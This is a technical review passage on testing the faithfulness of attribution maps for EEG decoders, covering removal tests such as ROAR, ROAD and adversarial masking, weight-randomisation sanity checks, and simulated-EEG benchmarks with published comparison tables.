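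Training a separate decoder on each frequency band shows which bands contain information about the decoded variable. *Online decoding of rat self-paced locomotion speed from EEG* (2026) trained and tested a recurrent network separately on five bands and found that frequencies below 8 Hz accounted for most of the performance. A network trained on the full signal might still use other bands, and testing this requires changing that network's input.

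### The frequency response of learned filters

The methods so far examine a decoder's response to particular trials. One can also examine its temporal filters without any data. A filter with weights $w_0, \dots, w_{L-1}$ multiplies the amplitude of a wave at frequency $f$ by

$$|H(f)| = \Big|\sum_{n=0}^{L-1} w_n\, e^{-2\pi i f n/f_s}\Big| ,$$

where $f_s$ is the sampling rate. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes this Fourier transform of the weights as a way to find a network's frequency sensitivity. The result is a gain in amplitude, its square is a gain in power, and the angle of the complex sum gives the phase shift.

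The gain shows how strongly a filter would pass a frequency if that frequency were present in the signal. In the example decoder, the gain is 1 at 8, 10, 12 and 20 Hz, although the signal contains nothing at 8 and 12 Hz. The EEGNet in the photograph experiment was trained on data limited to 1–40 Hz, so its gain above 40 Hz is almost arbitrary. A filter may also have a sharp peak at 10 Hz while the later layers do not use its output.

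Short filters cannot separate neighbouring frequency bands, because a filter's frequency resolution is about one divided by its duration. EEGNet's half-second filters resolve about 2 Hz. The Shallow ConvNet of Schirrmeister and colleagues computes log band power, much like a conventional motor imagery decoder. Its filters have 25 samples at 250 Hz, so they last a tenth of a second and resolve about 10 Hz. The filters of their Deep ConvNet have 10 samples and resolve 25 Hz, which is too coarse to separate mu from beta. Later layers of that network may separate the two, but the first filters do not show it.

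Some decoders use sinc filters to make the bands explicit. The network learns only a lower and an upper cut-off, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and computes the weights from them:

$$w_n = 2f_2\,\mathrm{sinc}(2f_2 n) - 2f_1\,\mathrm{sinc}(2f_1 n), \qquad \mathrm{sinc}(u) = \frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u},$$

with frequencies in cycles per sample and $n$ counted from the middle of the filter. An infinitely long filter of this kind would pass everything between the cut-offs and nothing else. A real one has to stop somewhere, and the usual taper that suppresses the resulting ripples blurs each cut-off. For a half-second filter the blur is about 6.6 Hz wide. A learned band of 8–13 Hz then passes part of the activity from about 5 to 16 Hz, so the two learned numbers suggest a sharper selection than the decoder makes.

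## Removal tests: does deleting the highlighted signal change the decision?

The basic check for faithfulness is to alter the signal at C3 and see whether the output changes. Removal tests extend this check to the whole ranking in an attribution map. If the map is faithful, replacing high-scoring parts of a trial should change the output more than replacing low-scoring ones. These tests are the usual measure of faithfulness, but their results depend heavily on what replaces the removed signal.

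### Curves and correlations

A deletion curve takes three steps:

1. Rank the parts of the trial by their attribution scores. The parts can be single samples, whole electrodes, stretches of time or frequency bands.
2. Replace the top 1% with a neutral value and record the probability that the decoder now gives to the class it first chose.
3. Do the same with the top 2%, 3% and so on.

If the ranking is faithful, deleting the highest-ranked parts first makes the decoder's predicted probability drop sharply early on, so the area under the deletion curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a neutral trial and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a faithful ranking makes the probability rise early and the area large.

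Deletion in this form removes the most relevant parts first, an order known as MoRF. The opposite order, LeRF, removes the least relevant parts first and should leave the decoder almost unharmed for a long time. Many studies plot accuracy over a set of trials in both orders and compute the area between the two curves. Hsieh and colleagues, whose AIM test comes up again below, define it as

$$\mathrm{ABC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{A^{L}_k - A^{M}_k}{A_0 - A_{\text{all}}},$$

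where $A^L_k$ and $A^M_k$ are the accuracies after step $k$ in the LeRF and MoRF orders, $A_0$ is the accuracy on intact trials and $A_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy when everything has been replaced. Suppose a decoder scores 80% on intact trials and 50% on fully replaced ones. If replacing the top fifth of the electrodes brings it to 60% and replacing the bottom fifth to 77%, that step contributes 17/30, or 0.57. A random ranking gives the same average curve in both orders, so its area should be zero.

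The LeRF curve depends on whether the map is signed. A signed ranking puts the strongest evidence against the class at the bottom, while an unsigned ranking puts it near the top and has scores near zero at the bottom.

Curves use only the order of the scores. The sensitivity test, which Ancona and colleagues proposed, also uses their size. It picks a random set $S$ of samples, sets them to zero, and compares the drop in output with the sum of their scores. Over many random sets, the quality of the map is the correlation

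$$r = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{(i,t)\in S} R_{it}\,,\;\; f(X) - f(X_{S\to 0})\Big).$$

For a linear decoder with gradient × input attributions, $r$ is exactly 1, because setting $x_i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, which is also the attribution score of $x_i$.

### What takes the place of a removed signal

A network with a fixed input shape needs input from every electrode, so a removal test has to replace the signal it deletes. The replacement rule is called the masking operator, and the simplest and most common one sets the signal to zero. Like the all-zero baseline of Integrated Gradients, a zeroed electrode is unlike anything in the training data, and zeroing single samples puts sharp spikes in the middle of a wave. When the decoder's accuracy falls, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar input.

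Image classifiers show how large the second effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the mean colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean pictures to 0.5% on the damaged ones. A new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first classifier had failed because they differed from the pictures it was trained on. The foundation models that Širca and colleagues tested behaved similarly when zeros replaced the signals from whole electrodes.

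Interpolation avoids the strange inputs but errs in the other direction, by understating a channel's importance. If the tester fills in C3 from its neighbours, much of the rhythm remains, because volume conduction spreads it to those electrodes too. Suppose the mu rhythm has an amplitude of 1 at C3 and 0.9 at each surrounding electrode. The interpolated channel then contains a rhythm of about 0.9, and the decoder gives nearly the same output. The test would rate C3 as unimportant even if the decoder used no other electrode.

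### Retraining, and what the mask gives away

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of unfamiliar inputs with RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They compute attribution maps for all training and test examples, replace the top-ranked fraction of each example with a fixed value, train a new network from scratch on the altered examples, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for several fractions, with five training runs for each. On images, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from noisy copies of the input, did much better. SmoothGrad-squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

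Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one that produced the maps. How much this matters shows up in their own artificial example. It has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

with the class given by the sign of $z$. Only four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only four features contain the class signal, but the distractor $\eta$ reaches all 16. They gave the 12 uninformative features the top ranks, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Removing these features from a fixed decoder quickly ruined its accuracy, while the retrained decoder lost nothing until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, because it exposed the bad ranking.

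However, the 12 features are suppressors. A least-squares decoder uses them to subtract $\eta$ from the other four, just as the decoder in the heartbeat example uses electrode 2. The fixed decoder did depend on them, as its loss of accuracy correctly indicated. The retrained decoder learned to cancel $\eta$ with the four remaining features. ROAR therefore measures which features the task needs, given what else is available, and reveals little about which features a particular decoder uses. When features duplicate each other, as those from neighbouring electrodes do, accuracy under ROAR may not fall until the last copy is removed.

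Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the pattern of missing parts. Suppose a motor imagery decoder has perfect maps, which highlight C3 in right-hand trials and C4 in left-hand trials. ROAR would flatten the highlighted channel in each trial. The new network could then identify the class perfectly from which channel is flat, so the perfect maps would receive the worst possible score.

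Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $x'$ be the example after replacement, $M$ the mask that marks the replaced parts and $C$ the class. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining values. The second term is the class information in the shape of the mask, which the last term cancels if the mask cannot be inferred from $x'$. Filling the removed parts with a fixed value reveals the mask, so the last term vanishes and the mask's class information still affects accuracy. To measure this effect, Rong and colleagues trained a network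 on the masks alone. For one attribution method, it classified a standard set of small images with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to recordings from people with and without autism, and compared attribution methods with random rankings. It averaged the maps for each participant group and facial emotion, and used the averages to choose which features to suppress. If the masks differed between emotions, the retrained network could have identified the emotion from the mask itself.

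Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making filled pixels hard to detect. Their method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If neighbours are missing too, the method solves their equations together. The noise keeps a network from recognising filled pixels by their exact fit to the formula. With a fixed filling value, the rankings of eight attribution methods under the MoRF and LeRF orders were uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.01). With noisy interpolation, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

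Both procedures can still give maps better scores for the wrong reason. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them. A blur that uses only the map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons on images and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Compact masks do more damage than scattered ones, even when neither depends on an explanation. When Song and colleagues removed half of each picture as one randomly placed rectangle, a retrained network reached 28% accuracy, compared with 71% when they removed the same area as random single pixels.

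For EEG, this makes it unsafe to compare maps of different resolution. A foundation model with one score per electrode and patch produces block-shaped masks, while EEGNet with one score per sample produces scattered ones, so the foundation model's map may do better on the test without being more faithful. Ranking whole electrodes, or time windows of equal length, gives every method a mask of the same shape and avoids much of the problem.

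### Seven methods on two EEG decoders

In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison of attribution methods for EEG interfaces. They used EEGNet and InterpretableCNN, a seven-layer network designed to detect drowsiness, on three data sets: four-class motor imagery from nine people, error responses from 26, and drowsiness during simulated driving from 11. They always tested the decoders on people who had not contributed training data.

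They compared seven attribution methods: the saliency map (the absolute gradient), gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP with the $\varepsilon$-rule, DeepLIFT, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The last two discard negative values as they propagate the gradient back through each rectified unit, and guided backpropagation also discards the gradient where the unit was inactive. The baseline was zeros for methods that need one.

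Cui and colleagues adapted the sensitivity test to EEG. Zeroing scattered samples adds high-frequency noise, so they zeroed one continuous stretch of one electrode's signal at a time, lasting between a tenth and half of the trial. They repeated this at 100 random positions for each trial and stretch length. For the scalp map, they zeroed each electrode once and computed a single correlation. They also ran the deletion test on single samples and on whole electrodes, using 900 to 1,100 trials per data set.

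Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT reached median correlations between 0.4 and 1, depending on the data set, decoder and stretch length. The medians for the saliency map, deconvolution and guided backpropagation were mostly around 0, no better than random maps. The deletion test separated the same two groups. With the first four methods, removing less than a tenth of the samples lowered the probability of the chosen class below 0.2 in every condition.

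Cui and colleagues explain the saliency map's failure with a linear decoder, where a sample's saliency score does not depend on its voltage but the effect of removing the sample is proportional to it. The argument is correct, but it also shows that the test was likely to favour the four winning methods, because they all multiply the gradient, or something like it, by the signal's distance from zero, and the test sets the signal to zero. The result holds for measuring what the recorded voltages contribute to the decoder's output relative to a flat line, but the methods might compare differently if the signal were replaced with something else.

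The correlations also varied widely between trials, even where the median was good. For motor imagery, with stretches half a trial long, they ranged from 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet and from 0.2 to 0.8 for InterpretableCNN. For drowsiness they stayed between 0.8 and 1. Cui and colleagues show one trial that both networks misclassified and for which the two maps looked alike. EEGNet's map passed the test, since deleting the highlighted 7% of the data reduced the probability of the chosen class from 0.5 to 0, although deleting all of CP1, the top electrode, reduced it only to 0.45. InterpretableCNN's map highlighted a quarter of a second at CP3, but deleting CP3 raised the probability of the wrong class from 0.6 to 0.98. The map therefore made CP3 look like the cause of the error, although the CP3 signal was lowering the probability of the wrong class.

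They therefore recommend printing the test results under every single-trial map and discarding maps that fail. This takes little effort and would have caught the CP3 case. They also recommend hiding scores below a manually chosen threshold in the figures and smoothing the rest over five samples. They run the deletion test on this processed map. Given what Song and colleagues found about blurring, this may make the explanation look somewhat better than it is.

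### Replacing a signal with an adversarial one

Hsieh and colleagues set out to test the masking operators along with the attribution methods. Their own operator, Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), takes its replacement values from an adversarial example, which is a copy of the input with small changes chosen to make the network fail. Starting from the trial plus a little random noise, the procedure repeats

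$$x^{\text{adv}} \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{\text{adv}}), y)\big)\Big)$$

ten times. $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss for the true class $y$, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the copy back whenever it strays further than $\epsilon$ from the original. They set $\epsilon$ so that the decoder performs at about chance on the complete adversarial trials. The test then copies adversarial values into the trial only where the ranking tells it to, and leaves the rest as recorded.

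For comparison, they filled the removed signal with zeros or with an extension of ROAD to EEG. The extension fills a missing electrode from its neighbours with the same weights of 1/6 and 1/12. It fills a missing time window with a rough random curve that passes through the recorded values at the window's start, middle and end. It replaces the amplitudes in a missing frequency band with the smooth $1/f$ background described in the previous section.

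In the EEG part of the study, Hsieh and colleagues tested EEGNet, InterpretableCNN and SCCNet, a network built around spatial filters, on four-class motor imagery, error-related responses and SSVEPs. They trained a separate decoder for each person and repeated the training with five random seeds. They ranked electrodes, time windows and frequency bands with six standard attribution methods and the absolute-value versions of four of them. The table gives the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves for some of these methods, averaged over data sets and decoders.

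| Ranking | Electrodes, zeros | Electrodes, interpolation | Electrodes, AIM | Time, AIM | Frequency, AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, signed | .148 | .024 | .002 | .007 | .258 |
| Gradient, absolute | .178 | .142 | .137 | .048 | .145 |
| Gradient × input, signed | .488 | .152 | .008 | .034 | .155 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | .500 | .166 | .010 | .045 | .154 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | .207 | .154 | .120 | .068 | .133 |
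| SmoothGrad-squared | .182 | .148 | .137 | .098 | .152 |
| Random | .046 | .005 | .001 | .003 | .003 |

On electrodes, Integrated Gradients scores .500 under zero masking, the best of any method, but only .010 under AIM, close to a random ranking. The zero-masking results agree with Cui and colleagues, who used two of the same data sets and two of the same decoders and also found Integrated Gradients and gradient × input far ahead of the absolute gradient. AIM reverses that order, so the disagreement comes from the masking operator, not from different recordings or networks.

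In a linear decoder with weights $w_i$, the adversarial procedure moves every voltage by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, so replacing sample $i$ with its adversarial value lowers the output by $\epsilon|w_i|$. Zeroing the sample lowers it by $w_i x_i$. The ideal ranking is therefore the absolute gradient for AIM and gradient × input for zero masking, so each removal operator is biased towards a different attribution method.

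The heartbeat example is an extreme case of this. In a trial of class +1, the electrodes read 6 and 5, and the decoder subtracts the second from the first to get 1. Gradient × input scores them +6 and −5. Zeroing electrode 1 gives −5, a wrong decision, while zeroing electrode 2 gives 6, a correct one, so the ranking looks perfect. If the adversary may move each voltage by 2, the readings become 4 and 7. Replacing either original reading alone with its adversarial value gives −1, a wrong decision, so the order makes no difference and the area between the curves is zero. Trials of class −1 work out the same way. Zero masking measures how much each recorded voltage pushed the output towards the class. AIM measures where a small change would do the most harm, and by that standard the suppressor matters as much as the signal electrode.

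For frequencies, the signed gradient scores highest under AIM, at .258 against .152 for SmoothGrad-squared. On electrodes it scores .002, because its positive and negative values cancel when summed over time. Its advantage on frequencies holds under the other two operators, which is stronger evidence than a high score under any one of them. It scores .232 with interpolation and .718 with zeros, and only signed SmoothGrad, which produces nearly the same map, does better. The choice for electrodes is less clear, but SmoothGrad-squared and the absolute gradient keep moderate scores under all three operators, whereas signed Integrated Gradients ranks first under one operator but scores almost zero under another.

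The zero-masking areas themselves need some caution. Hsieh and colleagues also publish the area over the MoRF curve (AOC) and the area under the LeRF curve (AUC), and by their definitions

$$\mathrm{ABC} = \mathrm{AOC} + \mathrm{AUC} - 1 .$$

The published numbers satisfy this relation to within .002 for electrodes under AIM, but not under zero masking. There, the other two areas imply .458 for Integrated Gradients on electrodes, compared with the published .500, and .371 for the signed gradient on frequencies, compared with the published .718. The cause may be clipping where accuracy fell below its value on fully masked trials. The contrast with AIM remains after the correction, but the sizes of the zero-masking areas are unreliable.

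Hsieh and colleagues offer two arguments that AIM is the better operator. The first is that a random ranking should have an area of zero. Zeros give .046 on electrodes, .126 on time windows and .069 on frequencies, while AIM never exceeds .003. Interpolation also passes this check, with areas of .002 to .006, so the argument rules out zeros but doesn't favour AIM over interpolation. The second is that zeros are much more destructive. With zeros, removing electrodes in random order lowered accuracy, on average over the curve, by 75% of the drop from removing all of them, compared with 47% with AIM.

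The second argument is consistency. For each combination of data set, decoder and feature type, Hsieh and colleagues ranked the attribution methods once by the MoRF curve and once by the LeRF curve, then correlated the two rankings. AIM gave the highest correlation in 17 of 27 EEG combinations, zeros in 6 and interpolation in 4. AIM led in 7 of 9 combinations for electrodes, 6 of 9 for frequencies and 4 of 9 for time windows. Its lowest correlation, −.040, was for time windows with SCCNet on SSVEPs, where the response to the flicker is steady and no moment matters much more than another.

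On electrodes, AIM's correlations lie between 0.77 and 0.88, but much of that comes from four signed methods scoring almost zero while the other six score about 0.13. Two rankings that shared only this split and ordered the methods at random within each group would have an expected rank correlation of 0.73. AIM therefore reliably separates signed from unsigned scores on electrodes, but the evidence for its finer rankings is much weaker. The absolute gradient and SmoothGrad-squared, for example, are tied to three decimals.

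The name AIM is also misleading, because the method adds false evidence to a nearly intact signal instead of masking information. A decoder could be extremely sensitive to a tiny change at an electrode that contributes little to its decisions on real recordings, and AIM would give a map a better score for highlighting that electrode. The adversarial values are also optimised together, so in a non-linear network, copying only a few of them into an otherwise intact trial may not have the effect that the full set had.

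Hsieh and colleagues note that they tested no transformers or foundation models, used few data sets, and had no data for which the relevant features were known in advance. They also note that consistent rankings do not prove that an operator is unbiased. To support AIM's choice of SmoothGrad-squared for electrodes, they show that it highlights the motor cortex opposite the imagined hand. This is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but a faithfulness test was supposed to avoid relying on plausibility.

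### Passing the test and looking right

Some developers of new decoders now publish removal curves along with their maps. *Cortical-SSM* (Suzuki, Nagashima and Sugiura, 2025) presents a motor imagery decoder with two parallel branches, one that keeps the electrodes separate and one that keeps the frequencies separate. A variant of Grad-CAM can therefore produce a map over electrodes and time from the first branch and one over frequencies and time from the second. In four-second trials of left- and right-hand imagery from two large data sets, the published maps concentrate on C3 and C4 and on activity around 10 Hz.

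Suzuki and colleagues tested the maps with insertion and deletion curves on 100 trials from each data set. The area under the insertion curve was larger, and the area under the deletion curve smaller, than for randomly selected features ($p < 0.001$). They conclude that the highlighted features are causally relevant to the model's predictions, but warn against reading the maps as evidence about the brain's own mechanisms. The test supports the claim of causal relevance only weakly, because a random ranking is easy to beat, and the four better methods in Cui and colleagues' study also beat one. Without a second attribution method, the curves also cannot show how much of the decoder's evidence the maps miss. They may well miss some, because the scalp map describes only the branch that handles each electrode separately, while the other branch can combine electrodes.

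For Cortical-SSM, the maps that passed the removal test also matched physiology. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, found with functional MRI that these two results need not go together. They trained convolutional networks to recognise movements, types of picture, and pain or social rejection from maps of brain activity, with ten training runs per data set. They measured plausibility by comparing each attribution map with a conventional statistical analysis of the same recordings. They measured faithfulness by setting the highest-scoring voxels to zero, up to half of the brain, and counting how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance.

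Methods that did better on one measure did worse on the other. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were more faithful, and gradient × input was similarly faithful. The absolute gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM were less faithful, but their maps looked more like the conventional analysis. Thomas and colleagues recommend the first group to researchers who want to understand the decoder and the second to those who use one to study the brain.

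The faithfulness ranking matches the one Cui and colleagues obtained for EEG, and it has the same weakness, because the test again replaced the signal with zeros. Zeros are easier to defend here, since each voxel held an estimated response and zero means no response. Even so, an adversarial replacement might have moved the gradient methods up the ranking, as it did for EEG electrodes. The plausibility result does not depend on a masking operator. Among the methods Thomas and colleagues compared, the one whose maps looked most like textbook brain activity did poorly on their removal test.

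## Tests with a known answer: simulated EEG and randomised models

The outcome of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed signal, but two other kinds of test avoid replacing any signal. Researchers can plant a signal in simulated EEG, train a decoder on the data and check whether the attribution map highlights the planted signal. They can also replace the decoder's trained weights with random numbers and check whether the map changes, as it should if it explains what the decoder has learned.

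Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, ran both tests on twelve attribution methods. Their literature search in November 2021 had found 5,951 papers on neural networks and EEG, of which 33 used some method to explain the network, most often saliency maps.

### Planting a signal

The simulation applies the mixing formula for volume conduction in the forward direction. A toolbox called SEREEGA places a small current source, a dipole, at a chosen point in a model of the head, gives it a waveform and computes the voltage at each electrode. Each simulated trial lasted one second, with 62 electrodes sampled 250 times a second. One dipole carried the planted signal. About 60 others, at random places in the brain, produced pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies like the EEG background. Each electrode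 also received independent white noise to imitate the amplifier. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal set three tasks:

- **Time.** Four classes of 10,000 trials contained a brief deflection. It was positive at 60 ms, positive at 900 ms, negative at 500 ms, or negative at 500 ms from a different group of sources.
- **Frequency.** Four classes contained a burst of activity at 3–8, 8–13, 14–30 or 30–58 Hz. The burst lasted 400 to 600 ms, and its source varied among 14 positions linked to movement.
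- **Space.** Two classes differed only in whether the source was in the left or the right hemisphere.

They trained a separate convolutional network for each task at five noise levels. At −3.5 dB the noise has about twice the power of the signal, and at −23 dB about 200 times.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Space (chance 50%) | Time (chance 25%) | Frequency (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
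| −12 dB | 94.3% | 95.4% | 84.5% |
| −16 dB | 87.8% | 90.2% | 70.1% |
| −19 dB | 82.1% | 84.9% | 57.1% |
| −23 dB | 71.7% | 73.7% | 42.0% |

At −23 dB the frequency decoder is wrong in more than half of the trials, so a map that misses the planted burst may still be faithful, because the decoder may have missed the burst too.

For time and frequency, they scored each map by its relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls where the planted signal is:

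$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}} .$$

For space this measure is useless, because volume conduction carries the signal to every electrode. They used the cosine similarity between the map $R$ and the true scalp distribution $a$ instead, which is 1 if the two have the same shape:

$$\cos(R, a) = \frac{\sum_i R_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}} .$$

(The published formula lacks the squares in the denominator.)

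### Randomising the weights and the labels

The randomisation tests come from work on images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates them with a linear function, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. For a deep network, one test replaces the trained weights with random ones, in all layers at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. A second test compares the trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which cannot learn anything general about the classes. A method that gives nearly the same map in either test is insensitive to what the network has learned. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient.

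Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal compared maps using absolute correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. In their summary, they marked a method as unreliable if the similarity exceeded 0.3, with a stronger mark above 0.5. They do not say whether randomising the labels meant retraining the network or only computing the map for a random class, which would be a weaker test.

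### Twelve methods compared

The comparison covered twelve methods. Seven were the plain gradient (saliency), gradient × input, LRP with the $\varepsilon$-rule, DeepLIFT, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. This report has not yet described the other five. Grad-CAM++ weights the feature maps using higher derivatives. ScoreCAM masks the input with each feature map and weights the map by the resulting class score. LayerCAM draws on all layers, FullGrad adds the contributions of the biases, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation. Integrated Gradients was not included, although a figure legend in the paper gives that name for "IxG".

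| Method | Time | Frequency | Space | Map changes after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | best | best | high | yes |
| LRP, gradient × input | close behind | close behind | high | yes |
| Grad-CAM | poor | poor | best | yes |
| ScoreCAM | poor | among the worst | best | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | worst | among the worst | high | no |
| Saliency | good | good | good | no |
| Guided backpropagation | good | good | among the worst | no |

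Saliency found the planted signals, but its maps were much the same for a randomised network. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal conclude that saliency, the most commonly used method in the EEG literature, was not specific to the class or the model. They generally recommend DeepLIFT or LRP. For scalp maps they recommend Grad-CAM, but only if the signal is strong, because its accuracy fell faster than that of other methods in heavy noise.

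LRP and gradient × input gave nearly identical maps, as expected when the non-linear functions are ReLUs. DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient × input ranked above saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, as they did in the removal tests of Cui and colleagues on real EEG. This agreement is useful support for the ranking because, unlike removal tests, a test with a planted signal does not depend on a masking operator.

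Grad-CAM's poor timing follows from the network's design. Four pooling steps each halve the number of time samples, so one time point in the late layers covers 16 samples, or 64 ms. That is longer than the earliest planted deflection, which was about 50 ms wide.

### What the scores reward

In the frequency task, the decoder had to recognise the frequency of the burst, but the score only measures whether the attribution falls within the burst's time window. A map with the right timing could attribute the decision to the wrong rhythm without lowering its score. The window covers about half of the trial, so a map that spread its scores evenly would reach about 0.5, while the summary counts a method as accurate above 0.55. The test is stricter for the brief deflections, where an even map would score 0.05 to 0.1. DeepLIFT's lead is therefore good evidence about timing but almost no evidence about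 spectral attribution. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal suggest following up a heatmap with methods that alter the frequency content.

In the spatial task, the true answer is the source's scalp distribution (its pattern), not the decoder's filter. Suppose the signal reaches one electrode with strength 1 and its neighbour with strength 0.9, and the decoder reads only the first. Gradient × input gives a map of (1, 0), which is faithful to the decoder but has a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the true pattern. A map of (1, 0.9) has a similarity of 1, although the decoder ignores the second electrode.

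Grad-CAM tends to produce the second kind of map. The network apparently combines the electrodes only in its last convolutional layer, since Grad-CAM could otherwise not have told them apart. Before that layer, a feature map at electrode $i$ holds roughly $a_i h_k(t)$, where $a_i$ is the strength of the signal there and $h_k(t)$ the filtered waveform. Grad-CAM gives all positions in a feature map the same weight $\alpha_k$, so its score is

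$$L_{it} \approx \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(a_i \sum_k \alpha_k h_k(t)\Big),$$

which follows $a_i$ whatever weights the decoder later gives to the electrodes. Its first place in the spatial task shows that it finds the signal on the scalp. It does not show that Grad-CAM finds the electrodes the decoder uses. The same reasoning may explain ScoreCAM's failure in the randomisation test. Its weights are class scores, which are positive if one uses probabilities, so even a random network would give a map of where the signal is strong.

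### Why a map can survive randomisation

The plain gradient failed the randomisation tests on simulated EEG, although according to Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal it was one of only two methods that passed the original tests on images. The way the maps are compared could explain part of the difference.

If two linear decoders have independent random weights $w$ and $w'$, and a trial $x$ is normally distributed noise, their gradient × input maps, $w_i x_i$ and $w'_i x_i$, have a correlation of zero. The absolute values of these maps have a correlation of 0.39, because both are large wherever the voltage is large. If the trial is zero except in a tenth of its samples, the correlation rises to about 0.6, which would exceed both thresholds in the 2023 comparison. The saliency function in Captum, one of the two software libraries used for the comparison, takes absolute values by default.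 Its maps are not multiplied by the voltage, but a convolutional network can still give maps from different weights a similar outline, because fewer filter positions cover the samples near the ends of a trial.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients failed the randomisation test with absolute scores but passed it with signed ones. They also found that randomisation and removal tests can disagree. On images, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants scored poorly under randomisation but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients when blurred patches replaced the important regions.

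Part of the explanation lies in SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A random number generator would thus pass with nearly the best possible score, and noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect. It would fail the planted-signal test, which is a good reason to run the two together.

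Even a faithful map may also stay the same when a network is randomised. Researchers often randomise from the top down, leaving the lower layers unchanged. If those layers ignore part of the input, changing the layers above them cannot make that part relevant. When Binder and colleagues randomised the image classifier VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the LRP maps kept much of their structure, and the same water and grass remained irrelevant. In networks with skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the output. Binder and colleagues therefore advise against ranking attribution methods by this test alone. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, leaves out SSIM because input structure that survives randomisation can keep the similarity misleadingly high. One of the two measures it reports instead,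 the rank correlation of absolute scores, can stay high for the same reason.

What these tests can show also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps both highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. Each trial in the EEG simulation held a single planted event, so any method that responds to the input had only one place to highlight. A harder test would put, for example, a P300 and a mu rhythm change into every trial, train a separate decoder on each, and check that their maps differ.

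Scores for explanations can also fail to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) evaluates networks that remove artefacts from EEG, and applies controls to one of them, EEGDNet. On all data sets, shuffling the attributions lowered every score that depends on them. On recordings with motion artefacts, however, the explanation score was 0.618 for the trained network and 0.639 for an untrained one. Without training, the two scores for the network's own behaviour fell from 0.375 to 0.009 and from 0.481 to 0.256. The paper recommends considering the explanation score only once the other two show behaviour worth explaining.

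### Benchmarks with suppressors

Simulated EEG is cleaner than recorded EEG. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal acknowledge that their simulated trials lack many artefacts found in real ones, and that real EEG changes with context and learning. The simulated noise sources are also unrelated to the task, whereas in a real experiment eye movements or visual alpha can differ between the classes.

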